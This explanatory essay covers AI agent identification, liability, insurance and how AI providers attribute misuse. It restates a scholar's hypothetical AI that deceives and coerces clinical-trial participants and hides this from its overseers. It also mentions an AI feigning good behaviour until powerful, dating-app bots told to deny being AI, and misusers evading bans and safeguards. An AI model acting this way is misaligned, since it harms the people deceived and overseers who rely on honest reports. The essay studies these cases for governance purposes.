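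If agent attacks resemble terrorism in this respect, identifiers would add little to deterrence in the worst cases. Raising the chance of being traced from 97% to 99% would hardly affect an attacker's decision. The argument for identifiers is stronger if agent attacks are harder to solve, and they could be. Many of the methods in the policy brief depend on people who talk to each other, make phone calls and sometimes inform on their friends. An attacker who used agents instead of accomplices would give investigators fewer of these leads.

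An attack by an AI agent could also have many more suspects than a nuclear attack. Lieber and Press argue that investigators could easily trace a nuclear attack from a terrorist group to its sponsor, because few states sponsor terrorism and only one of those, Pakistan, had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. Leah objects that the material might come from an individual, such as the renegade nuclear scientist A.Q. Khan. This objection is far more serious for AI agents, because almost anyone can obtain one.

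Another part of the argument doesn't apply well to AI agents. Lieber and Press reason that a leader who didn't fear retaliation would launch a nuclear weapon directly, so only leaders who do fear it have any use for a terrorist intermediary. Their suspects are therefore deterrable almost by definition. But a lone person who wants to kill thousands has no missiles to launch, and an agent might be the only means available, so the potential attackers still include people who don't care about being caught.

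The figures also measure attribution, not deterrence. All 37 attacks happened even though the attackers were very likely to be identified. The data can't show how many other people gave up because they expected to be caught, and the attackers who went ahead were presumably the hardest to deter.

Deterrence depends on the attacker's own estimate of the chance of being caught. Lieber and Press complain that American officials undermine deterrence by understating their ability to trace a nuclear attack. Agent IDs might therefore help if they convinced potential attackers that anonymity was impossible, even if investigators would have found the culprit without them. This benefit depends on the IDs' reputation, which a few well-known cases of stolen IDs could destroy.

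### Attackers out of reach, and harm that can't be undone

Correctly identifying attackers doesn't deter them if they can't be punished. Many of the most serious cybercriminals are beyond the reach of American law enforcement, as The Cipher Brief observes, and an isolated state such as North Korea has less to lose from economic sanctions. In 2014 American prosecutors indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking, but an indictment is unlikely to lead to prison when the defendants work for their own government. In terms of Becker's formula, better tracing raises the chance of identifying such people, but the chance of punishing them stays close to zero.

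Catastrophes also create a problem for deterrence that ordinary crime doesn't. Becker asked how many offences a society should tolerate, given that catching more offenders costs more money. This is a reasonable way to think about burglary. But if 1,000 people wanted to release a dangerous pathogen and had AI agents capable of helping them, a threat that deterred 99% of them would still leave ten attacks, and punishing the attackers afterwards wouldn't undo the deaths. By criminal justice standards, that threat would be a remarkable success.

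Deterrence can still be worth having in such cases, because ten attacks do much less harm than a thousand. But it can't replace measures that work on people who aren't afraid of being traced, such as refusing to sell them the pathogen.

### Making careless operators more careful

Punishing an operator can give the operator a reason to test an agent, limit its permissions and monitor what it does, even though the punishment does not deter a misaligned agent itself. Economists would call this inducing care. It relies on the same calculation as deterrence, but its assumptions are much easier to satisfy.

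Suppose a company can spend $10,000 a year on monitoring its agents, and this would cut the yearly chance of an accident that costs other people $5 million from 1% to 0.5%. Monitoring would prevent an average of $25,000 of harm a year, more than it costs. But if the company pays for the damage only when someone traces the accident to it, its own expected saving is *p* × $25,000, where *p* is the probability of tracing. Monitoring saves the company money only if *p* is above 0.4. If *p* is 0.3, the expected saving is $7,500, and the company skips the monitoring. If identifiers raised *p* to 0.9, the expected saving would be $22,500, and the company would pay for the monitoring.

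Such a large increase is more believable for a careless company than for an attacker. The company has little reason to remove the ID, and it usually has a known address, customers and money to lose, although some operators are too poor to pay for the damage they cause. It also gives up much less, since it only has to spend $10,000, while the attacker in the earlier example had to forgo $1 million.

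Tracing is most likely to change the behaviour of operators who are easy to identify and sensitive to punishment, and careless companies fit that description better than terrorists do. Baliga and colleagues' advice to concentrate on the most deterrable parties supports this, although they were writing about hostile states.

More careful operators could also make deliberate attacks harder. A company that might be blamed for what someone does with a stolen ID has a reason to guard it, and well-guarded IDs are harder for attackers to use. But an operator can take only the precautions it knows about, so fear of a lawsuit won't help it prevent a kind of misalignment that nobody understands. Very rare disasters are also easy to ignore when budgets are tight.

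Neither deterrence nor care requires the operator's name to be public. The company in the example pays for monitoring because it expects a court to identify it, and an accountable pseudonym would be enough for a court to do so. A public name would add the fear of losing customers, which may matter more to some companies than the fear of being sued.

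## Liability and insurance when the operator must be found

The company in the monitoring example took more care because it expected a court to identify it and make it pay for any damage under tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. The threat fails if nobody can find the operator or if the operator can't pay. Agent identifiers can help victims find an operator, but a catastrophe would cost far more than most operators own.

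### What a claim has to establish

To get compensation from the retailer whose agent overwhelmed it, the price service would have to name a defendant, prove that the defendant's agent caused the slowdown, usually show that the defendant was careless, and then collect the money. If the retailer has liability insurance, the insurer will have set the premium before the slowdown and will want proof that the claim involves an agent it covers.

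The price service could start with an accountable pseudonym for the retailer, but it needs the retailer's legal name to win a judgment. Proving causation can require much more detail, because several companies' agents may have contributed to the harm. Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, imagines one company's agent handing work to a second company's agent, which calls on a third's. If the harm comes from how the agents interact, then without a record of what passed between them, a victim would find it almost impossible to show which one caused it, and a court would have no evidence for dividing the blame.

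Existing legal rules fit this situation poorly. The rules on faulty components assume that a manufacturer chose its product's parts in advance, but an agent can pick its helpers while running. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But as Srinivasan points out, the law doesn't settle which of three companies should answer for what their agents did together.

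Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log of every handoff, recording which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Legislators would also have to decide how to divide liability, perhaps by presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. The logs would identify each agent and its developer, but not its operator.

Sometimes the defendant also needs to identify somebody. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a developer might argue that a user who bypassed its model's safeguards was the real cause of the harm. The developer would then have to prove who the user was and that the user did it. Developers therefore have their own reason to keep good account records, since without them they could lose this defence.

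Insurers have less trouble identifying their customers, because customers sign contracts. To set a premium, an insurer needs to know how often similar agents cause losses and how careful the customer is. Records of past losses can help estimate that frequency without naming anyone. Judging a customer's care is harder and usually requires inspecting the customer.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, use the term *thin identity* for a link between an AI's action and a responsible human, which is close to an owner binding. *Thick identity* means dividing AI systems into distinct agents, each with stable and coherent goals, so that the law can hold the agents themselves accountable.

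A story set in 2030 illustrates the difference between thin and thick identity. A man asks Claude to speed up his home internet, and it creates 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because his network has been using nearby access points, including a defence contractor's. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody will claim the copy of Claude that approved the connection. Thin identity would let the FBI find out who deployed that copy, while thick identity would settle whether Claude and its copies are one agent or 18.

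Arbel and colleagues argue that punishing only humans leaves a gap, because even careful people will be unable to predict or watch everything their agents do. They compare this to a legal system in which only Wal-Mart could be held liable if one of its employees went on a murderous rampage, even though the employee is the person best placed to prevent the murders. Similarly, they think an agent that pursues goals will avoid doing harm if the penalty would set those goals back.

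To deter harm, a penalty has to fall on the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna is blamed for whatever either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. If the twins share all their goals, Anna may willingly take the punishment while Betty continues to misbehave, so a court would have to treat them as one. Two copies of an AI model could resemble the twins in either case, and nobody can reliably tell which from the outside.

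### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An AI manager would hold its master cryptographic key and issue limited permissions to other AIs. One might be allowed to inspect network settings, and another to spend up to $100.

Anything an AI did with the A-corp's credentials would legally count as the A-corp's own act, so the company couldn't blame a rogue sub-agent. The proposal provides thin identity by letting an investigator trace the signature on an action to the master key, then use a registry to find the human owner.

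The argument for thick identity depends on economic incentives. An AI needs computing power and other resources to achieve anything, so an AI manager has good reason to give broad permissions only to AIs that share its goals. If it chooses badly, its A-corp's assets will be wasted and the A-corp will eventually fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents with coherent goals, without anyone having to work out what those goals are.

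This is a prediction about a market that doesn't exist yet. Arbel and colleagues built an interactive simulation in which language models adjust to changing legal penalties, but it bears only on whether models respond to incentives, not on whether groups of them would sort themselves into coherent companies.

Arbel and colleagues doubt that voluntary registration would be enough, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it, and a money launderer would prefer not to know who owns an agent. They would eventually require agents to present A-corp credentials and businesses to check them, perhaps only in high-risk areas such as finance and healthcare. A business would not ordinarily learn the owner's name, much as a shop can accept a credit card while the bank keeps the account details. That would make the credential an accountable pseudonym. However, they also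 want changes of ownership recorded publicly, as with real estate, which would presumably let anyone look up the owner. The pseudonym would protect owners only if the registry kept those records closed.

They answer three objections:

- *The proposal treats AIs as if they were people.* They reply that it requires only that AIs behave as if they have goals, whether or not they feel anything.
- *An AI might behave well until it is powerful enough to turn on people, and an A-corp would help it gather resources.* They reply that courts could see and confiscate those resources, that a legal way to prosper makes going rogue less attractive, and that other A-corps would have an interest in stopping a rogue.
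- *AIs could end up controlling much of the economy.* They reply that the profits from automation have to go somewhere, and that governments could tax A-corps and voters could restrict them.

The second reply matters most for catastrophic risk, but it is not very reassuring, because an AI that expects its plan to succeed has little reason to fear that a court will confiscate its assets afterwards. Arbel and colleagues list "catastrophic one-shot harms" among the challenges to their proposal, but none of their replies addresses them directly.

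Limited liability adds to the problem because an A-corp's owners would normally lose no more than they had invested. Courts could hold them personally liable in some cases, such as when they had given the company too little money to cover its risks. Arbel and colleagues are willing to tighten this rule if experience shows a need. As it stands, an A-corp could be fully traceable and still have almost no assets to pay for the harm it causes.

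### When the operator can't pay

Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) showed that people take too many risks and too few precautions when they can't pay in full for the harm they might cause. Lawyers call such people judgment-proof. Someone with $30,000, for example, will treat a possible liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have.

An operator with $5 million in assets whose agent could cause a $10 billion accident can lose only 0.05% of that amount. If the chance of such an accident is 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected harm is $1 million a year, but the operator's own expected loss is at most $500. If spending $10,000 a year on monitoring would halve the risk, it would prevent an average of $500,000 of harm a year but save the operator at most $250, so the operator would have no financial reason to do it.

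Tracing does little to make monitoring worthwhile for the operator. If investigators could trace 30% of such accidents, monitoring would save the operator $75 a year. With perfect tracing it would save $250, still only a fortieth of its cost.

*Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) distinguishes defendants who often escape suit, and so pay on average a fraction of the harm, from judgment-proof defendants, who pay up to a fixed cap. If *p* is the chance of being traced and successfully sued, the average payment for an accident is *p* times the harm or the defendant's assets, whichever is smaller. Raising *p* from 0.3 to 1 would increase the operator's average payment for a $1 million accident from $300,000 to the full $1 million. For the $10 billion accident, the average payment would rise from $1.5 million to $5 million, which is all the operator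 has, and the victims would still be $9.995 billion short.

Two complications don't change the conclusion of this example. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan note that a judgment-proof party can sometimes take too much care, because a court can't take money the party has already spent on precautions. Here that would be worth at most another dollar a year to the operator. Shavell found that the problem is less severe when courts hold people liable only for negligence, since a careful operator would then owe nothing. But the operator would still spend $10,000 to avoid an expected loss of $500.

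Voluntary insurance doesn't solve the problem either. A policy covering the whole $10 billion would cost at least $1 million a year, and all but $500 of that would cover harm the operator would never have had to pay for. Shavell concluded that people with few assets may rationally go without insurance.

Many companies deploying agents could be in this position. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes AI legal services as a classic case, since early-stage companies with limited funds often provide them. Many of them also limit their liability in their terms of service. The largest AI developers can pay for much more, though not for everything. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests asking whether they would be judgment-proof if courts held them liable for about $20 billion, because insurers could feasibly cover all or most of that sum. By this measure,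 the $10 billion accident is insurable, but it is difficult to get somebody to buy the policy.

### Charging for the catastrophe that didn't happen

Even the richest company can't pay for the worst disasters. In Noema, law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The compensation would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy, and beyond that point the developer has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets.

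In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes making companies pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller accident in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages on top of compensation to reflect the avoided catastrophe.

Weil imagines an AI system that can't find enough volunteers for a clinical trial it is running, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human overseers. The drug causes 100 participants $100,000 of harm each, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each of the 100 participants receives another $20 million.

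Weil would also apply strict liability, under which a victim doesn't have to prove negligence. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* explains that a victim would otherwise have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and that current law doesn't count deciding not to build the system as a precaution. American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities and could extend it to some kinds of AI. Strict liability would make lawsuits easier to win, but the victim would still have to find the right defendant.

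The punitive damages would need a bigger change in the law. Courts normally award them only for malicious or reckless behaviour, are reluctant to let them greatly exceed compensation, and have never based them on harm that didn't occur. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change. Somebody would also have to estimate the chance of the catastrophe, though Weil replies that regulators would have to do the same, earlier and with less evidence.

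*Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* objects to strict liability because it would require businesses to insure against many injuries that other policies already cover. Customers would pay for the duplicate cover through higher prices, and could end up worse off even if AI became somewhat safer. This seems a serious concern for everyday injuries, but it has less force against catastrophes, which few people's existing policies would cover in full.

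Weil's proposal depends heavily on what Weil calls warning shots, accidents small enough to compensate but that reveal a much larger danger. If companies don't expect any, the threat of punitive damages won't influence them. Weil also acknowledges that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents without doing much about the large ones.

If a deployment as risky as the clinical trial led to a successful lawsuit only one time in ten because the agents were hard to trace, the company would pay an average of $200 million for imposing a $2 billion risk. A court could multiply the award by ten to compensate, but the resulting $20 billion might bankrupt the company. Investigators tend to put less effort into incidents that do less damage, so they might fail to trace warning shots. Better identification could therefore do more good after a warning shot than after a catastrophe.

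The proposal would work much better against a rich developer than a poor operator. If the operator with $5 million had run the clinical trial, ordinary compensation alone would have bankrupted it, leaving no money to pay punitive damages.

### Finding someone who can pay

One remedy is to require operators to carry insurance or hold enough assets to cover the harm they might do. Shavell (2005) found in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that such rules can make people more careful, but may also exclude people with few assets whose activities would be worthwhile. Compulsory insurance makes customers more careful only if the insurer can see how careful they are.

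In the running example, the operator would pay about $1 million a year for full cover. If the insurer could verify that monitoring halved the risk, it could reduce the premium by $500,000, so the operator would be willing to spend $10,000 on monitoring. If the insurer couldn't verify this, the premium would stay the same. The operator would then have even less reason to pay for monitoring than without insurance, because the insurer would cover the damage.

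Insurance requires a label on the agent or its actions, so that victims can connect the agent to a policy and services can turn away uninsured agents. But the label could be just a policy number, with the insurer keeping the operator's name on file, as often happens after a car accident.

Under nuclear law in many countries, the operator of a plant is the only party liable for an accident, even if a supplier's faulty part caused it. Lawyers call this channelling. Victims don't have to work out which of many companies was at fault, and the operator must carry insurance. Trout (2024) draws on this precedent in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* to argue for clearly assigned liability and mandatory insurance for AI, as a supplement to regulation.

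Channelling liability to one party works well for nuclear power partly because it is easy to tell which plant had the accident. For AI, the law could channel liability to the company that developed or hosted the model, but a victim would then need to know whose model was running. A signature like the one that ChatGPT agent attaches to its web requests would be enough to show this without revealing the user. If an agent combined several companies' models, the law would need a rule, such as Srinivasan's presumption about the coordinating agent, to determine which company paid.

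The American version of the nuclear system, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, also limits how much the industry has to pay, and the public in effect bears any losses above the limit. Weil thinks a similar limit would be a mistake for AI. Regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, but nobody knows how to guarantee the safety of very capable AI systems, so Weil wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

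Weil would therefore require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer couldn't deploy a model unless it persuaded an insurer to cover it or investors to put up the money instead. This would put pressure on developers before any accident, and applying it would require knowing only who the developer is.

| Remedy | Who pays | What somebody has to identify |
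|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit against the operator | The operator, up to its assets | The operator's legal name, and usually the agent that did the harm |
| A-corp | The A-corp, and its owners in some cases | The A-corp whose credentials the agent used |
| Compulsory insurance for operators | The insurer, up to the policy limit | The policy that covers the agent |
| Liability channelled to a developer or provider | That company and its insurer | Whose model was running |
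| Weil's punitive damages | The developer or deployer, or its insurer | Whose system caused the near miss, and how much worse it could have been |

Making developers pay has a great advantage because there are fewer of them than operators and they have more money. It also works better for downloaded models, at least in principle. Weil thinks that if a terrorist group built a bioweapon using a modified version of a model that Meta had released openly, a court could plausibly hold Meta liable. The victims' lawyers would have to show which model the group had used, which might be difficult after heavy modification, but they wouldn't have to find the terrorists.

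If the law makes only the developer liable, an operator who expects the developer to pay has less reason to be careful. Developers could respond by charging risky customers more or refusing to serve them, and to do so they would want to know who their customers are. Such a law could therefore lead developers to identify more operators themselves.

### What insurers have started to cover

Insurers have begun to offer policies for AI agents, though for fairly modest losses. Fortune (2025) reported the launch of AIUC, a start-up that combines insurance for agents with a safety standard called AIUC-1. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune that insurance creates a financial incentive to reduce risk, and that insurers can often require particular precautions.

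In February 2026, AIUC issued a policy to ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voices. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) describes it as the first insurance policy for an AI agent. It covers data leaks and financial losses caused by an agent's false statements. This coverage would suit a customer service agent that promises the wrong refund much better than an agent that helps somebody make a pathogen.

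One of AIUC-1's approximately 50 requirements addresses the problem of proving what an agent did. As reproduced on myctrl.tools, it requires companies to keep logs of their AI systems' actions and outputs, where permitted, to help investigate incidents. The suggested evidence includes timestamps, inputs, outputs and user actions, and the requirement comes up for review every 12 months.

Such logs could help an insurer confirm that the insured agent caused a loss and check whether the customer had been careful. According to Shavell's argument, an insurer needs this information. But the insured company holds the logs, so a victim would still need some other way to find out whose agent caused the damage before anyone could consult them.

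It also matters who checks the precautions. Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies that were paid by the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if the agents they certified caused losses. That incentive is weaker if other insurers cover much of those losses, and TBPN Digest notes that traditional insurers back the ElevenLabs policy.

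For now, this market reaches companies that want to reassure their business customers, and these companies are already easy to find. A criminal has no reason to apply for a certificate, and investigators trying to identify the operator of a malicious agent have to rely on records that the operator never agreed to share.

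## How AI providers attributed state and criminal misuse

AI providers hold many of those records. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, can usually see what an account asked for, when, and from which network address. Both publish reports on accounts they have banned for misuse. The reports cover ordinary chatbot use as well as agents, but the account records are similar for both. The providers had no agent identifiers, so their cases indicate roughly how much an investigation can establish without them.

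AI providers can usually trace misuse well enough to ban someone. They less often link it to a named person or organisation, at least in public, and when they do, the operator has often accidentally revealed something.

### How providers noticed the misuse

Anthropic's August 2025 *Threat Intelligence Report* first describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and demand ransoms. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic's analysts found it through "ad hoc threat hunting", or actively searching for misuse. They used the same method to find a Chinese hacker who targeted Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases. An investigation can't start until somebody notices the activity, and the hacker's campaign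 lasted nine months.

Automated checks can be much faster when the attacker is already known. In October 2024 a North Korean group that infects software developers through fake job interviews opened four Claude accounts, using network addresses and domains that Google and the security company Silent Push had already reported. Anthropic banned two of the accounts before they had sent a prompt, and the group abandoned the other two. The group continued its attacks without Claude, and outside researchers count more than 140 victims.

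Other cases began with a tip or a coincidence. Public reporting led Anthropic to North Koreans who were using Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs under false identities, and private exchanges with other investigators led it to more of their accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) credits the group All Eyes on Wagner with exposing a Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI with the lead that exposed a Kenyan campaign of fake grassroots tweets. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that scammers, probably in Cambodia, sent bulk text messages to American phone numbers and happened to reach an OpenAI investigator.

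Investigating a blocked request can also uncover a larger operation. In May 2026 Anthropic's biological safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making the chikungunya virus spread better and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American AI models.

### The clues that tied accounts to people

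AI providers attributed some misuse by tracing technical details that the operators had reused. One group of Chinese-language users had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages, so OpenAI could connect them to hackers whom two security companies were already tracking. Anthropic connected about 70 supposedly independent news sites to a single Claude account because they all ran on the same hosting setup. The sites' domains were registered within ten weeks, and on one day the sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. Anthropic traced them to LKM Company, a French advertising agency.

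Many operators told the chatbot who they were. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so three Iranian propaganda operations signed up with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which hide a user's location. But they repeatedly mentioned their locations, institutions and jobs in conversation, and the documents they produced had official branding in the footers. Anthropic checked these details against public sources and named the three institutions.

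The larger of two cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, was similar. Russian operatives ran a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its main purpose was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The operatives reached ChatGPT through VPNs and mostly used it to write progress reports for an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases OpenAI didn't see them use its models to write the propaganda itself. These reports nevertheless exposed campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia, according to Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and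 Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

Providers can also match a model's output with something that later appears in public. Anthropic reported that malware samples appeared on VirusTotal, a website that checks files for viruses, within two hours of Claude generating the code for a Russian-speaking developer. In another case, a post by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Africa matched Claude's text exactly. Such a match connects what an affected party sees with what a provider's records show, closing the gap that Chocron and colleagues described. This works only if the output is distinctive and becomes public. A more systematic version is to search provider logs for a deliberately planted signal.

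A provider can recognize an operator by their habits without learning their name. Someone in rural Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news, but used a program that always requested 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions. Anthropic expected this person to return under new accounts and built a detector for the pattern, which then works like a persistent pseudonym that the operator never agreed to.

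Payment records appear in Anthropic's 2026 report mostly as something operators faked, using stolen or virtual cards, rather than as a way to identify them. Anthropic's investigators also no longer treat a sophisticated attack as a sign of a well-funded state, because AI lets a lone hacker run one. Coding style is weaker evidence of who the attacker is when a model wrote the code.

Much of this evidence exists because people were careless, as was the case when CrowdStrike traced the handle "cpyy" to a Chinese military unit. A French-speaking data thief exposed the address of a server used in the thefts. Someone planning a catastrophe would presumably be more careful. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a researcher redesigning toxins for a national programme told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports, but still revealed enough for Anthropic to work out that a state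 was paying for the research.

### How sure the providers were

The most prominent attribution to a state came in November 2025, in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Hackers had used Claude Code against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The agent did 80–90% of the work of the intrusions, according to a news account, SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Its September 2026 report calls the same campaign "suspected" state-sponsored, which is compatible with the earlier description because high confidence falls short of proof.

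Anthropic grades its confidence as high, medium or low, without attaching probabilities, and may give different grades to different claims in the same case. In one case, a Chinese operation used Claude to write daily briefings on dissidents for government officials. Anthropic had high confidence that two clusters of accounts belonged to the same operator, but only medium confidence that the operator was a contractor working for government clients rather than a state body. In another case, someone tried to recruit informants against Uyghurs in Syria, and Anthropic had low confidence that a contractor was responsible. This fits Rid and Buchanan's observation that investigators become less certain as they move from how an operation worked to who was behind it.

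OpenAI banned a cluster of Korean-language accounts that worked on malware and phishing emails, but declined to attribute them. The accounts were active during hours that matched the time zones of China and Korea, and their activity overlapped with a campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions that the security company Trellix had described. This evidence was consistent with North Korean involvement, but OpenAI wrote that it couldn't make the attribution independently. The language and time zone would also fit operators in South Korea.

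Providers' public reports often trace misuse only to a country. OpenAI's June case study, *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026), describes accounts that "likely originated in China", whose users wrote in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs. That would be weak evidence for retaliating against a government, although OpenAI may have had more that it didn't publish.

Providers name companies and institutions, and they publish online handles such as "JackPoterz", used by a Russian-speaking spy. They seldom publish a person's legal name, though they may know it. In the Central African case, All Eyes on Wagner and its partner organisation independently confirmed the individuals' identities, but Anthropic's report doesn't name them. Anthropic evidently also knew a good deal about two members of a Chinese hacking group, including that both were undergraduates at a university in Hunan and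 that one was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

### What it took to act

| Case | Provider | Identity made public | What the provider did | Identity needed for that step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft and extortion, 2025 | Anthropic | An unnamed criminal | Banned the accounts and shared technical clues | The accounts |
| Fake job interviews, 2024 | Anthropic | A known North Korean campaign | Banned two accounts before any prompt | A match with known network addresses and domains |
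| Korean-language malware, 2025 | OpenAI | None beyond the language | Banned the accounts and shared technical clues | The accounts |
| Social Research Center, 2026 | OpenAI | Operators in Russia | Banned the accounts and informed authorities | The accounts |
| Kenyan fake tweets, 2026 | Anthropic | A marketing persona, no real name | Banned the account and built a detector | The account and its habits |
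| Network of 70 news sites, 2025–26 | Anthropic | LKM Company | Banned the account and the company | The account, and the company's name to exclude it |
| Copying of Claude's abilities, 2026 | Anthropic | Alibaba | Banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts | The organisation, to recognise its other accounts |

In most of these cases the provider needed to know only which accounts to close. Warning a victim requires knowing who the victim is, and the attacker's name adds little. The name becomes necessary when someone wants to arrest, sue or impose sanctions on the operator. Both companies report sharing information with authorities in many cases, but rarely report what the authorities did with it. The cases are therefore poor evidence on deterrence, which depends on what happens to people after they are traced.

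Closing accounts often only delays misuse. After Anthropic banned the platform that served virologists, its operator regained access within days and, within weeks, was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop it further. A Russian influence operation called Stop News returned to ChatGPT after OpenAI exposed it in 2024. A group in northern Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets had already built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

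The Alibaba case shows why a provider might want to know which organisation is behind an account, even if the provider never goes to court. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company was collecting Claude's reasoning to train its own models, in nearly 3 million exchanges a day at the peak. When Anthropic closed the first pool of fraudulent accounts, Alibaba moved to a second. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind such accounts so that it can act against the whole operation at once, instead of banning accounts one by one.

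Biology provides a stronger reason, because a request about how a virus evades immunity could come from a vaccine developer or from someone making a weapon, and the wording may be identical. The chikungunya application worried Anthropic partly because scientists would do the work at a military research institute. In two other cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, and the safety filter let most of the work through because much of it could equally have led to medicines.

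Anthropic concluded that filters alone couldn't separate good uses of the most advanced biological capabilities from bad ones, and that the only safe way to offer these capabilities is to restrict them to trusted users. Reyzelman's objection that identity reveals little about intent still applies, since a respectable scientist can have a dangerous employer. But knowing the user's institution helps when the request reveals even less. The user proves this identity to the provider, so the agent doesn't have to show it to every website it visits.

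An institution's name alone is weak evidence. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with the institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### What the reports leave out

Providers choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic acknowledges that it picked the most notable and novel ones. OpenAI reported on more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. Outsiders don't know how many other cases the companies caught but did not publish, and even the companies don't know how many they missed. If careful operators are harder to catch, the published cases will overstate how often operators reveal themselves. They will also overstate how often attribution succeeds, because companies have less to report when an investigation fails.

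Outsiders can check some of the evidence. Anthropic published domains, network addresses and social media accounts for many of its cases, but not the conversations or account records that linked them to particular people. Independent work sometimes supports a provider's findings. For example, Anthropic saw one surveillance company build a product that closely resembled one journalists at Forbidden Stories had found in a leaked brochure three years earlier.

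Providers also make mistakes about events they can't see. In 2024 OpenAI judged that the operation Stop News had spread fairly widely, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. OpenAI revised its assessment after the French agency VIGINUM and other researchers showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. That error concerned the operation's reach, but an attribution that relies on what users claim in conversation could go wrong in the same way. For instance, a group building software for attack drones told Claude that it had funding from Russia's defence ministry, which Anthropic couldn't verify.

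Anthropic's commercial interest is another reason for caution, because it competes with Alibaba and gains if governments restrict the kind of copying it describes. The accusation could still be true, but an outside check would be more useful here than for an accusation against a small-time scammer.

### Whether an identifier would have added anything

An agent identifier probably would not have helped much in the extortion case. Anthropic knew which account was involved once its analysts found the activity, and the delay came before that. The victims might have known to call Anthropic if the agent had identified itself, but an agent does not need to identify itself to break into a network.

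Linking activity across providers is more promising. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that operators often use different models for different parts of their work. In 2024, OpenAI banned an influence operation it called "A2Z". Anthropic later banned the same people, but OpenAI learned this only when Anthropic published a report. If both companies had seen the same persistent pseudonym, they could have made the connection without waiting for a report or learning a legal name. But it would also have let them link the activity of everyone else who used both services, which is a large loss of privacy in return for catching a few propagandists sooner.

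Some victims needed to know only that they were talking to an AI. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as real people. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted over 4,700 invented characters talking to at least 25,000 users. A notice saying "this is an AI" would have ruined the deception, but the studio controlled the apps and had instructed the characters never to admit that they were automated, so it would have removed any notice it could. The app stores would have had to enforce a rule requiring the notice, and the studio had already designed its apps to hide features from the stores' reviewers.

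Verified names at sign-up would have made it more expensive to open thousands of false accounts. Anthropic already demands proof of identity from some users when it sees signs of resale or of access from a country it doesn't serve, and bans those who fail to provide it. Checking every user would catch people who currently avoid suspicion, but it would also give criminals a reason to steal verified identities. One Russian-speaking criminal has already done this by tricking people into completing genuine identity checks at other online services and then taking over the verified sessions.

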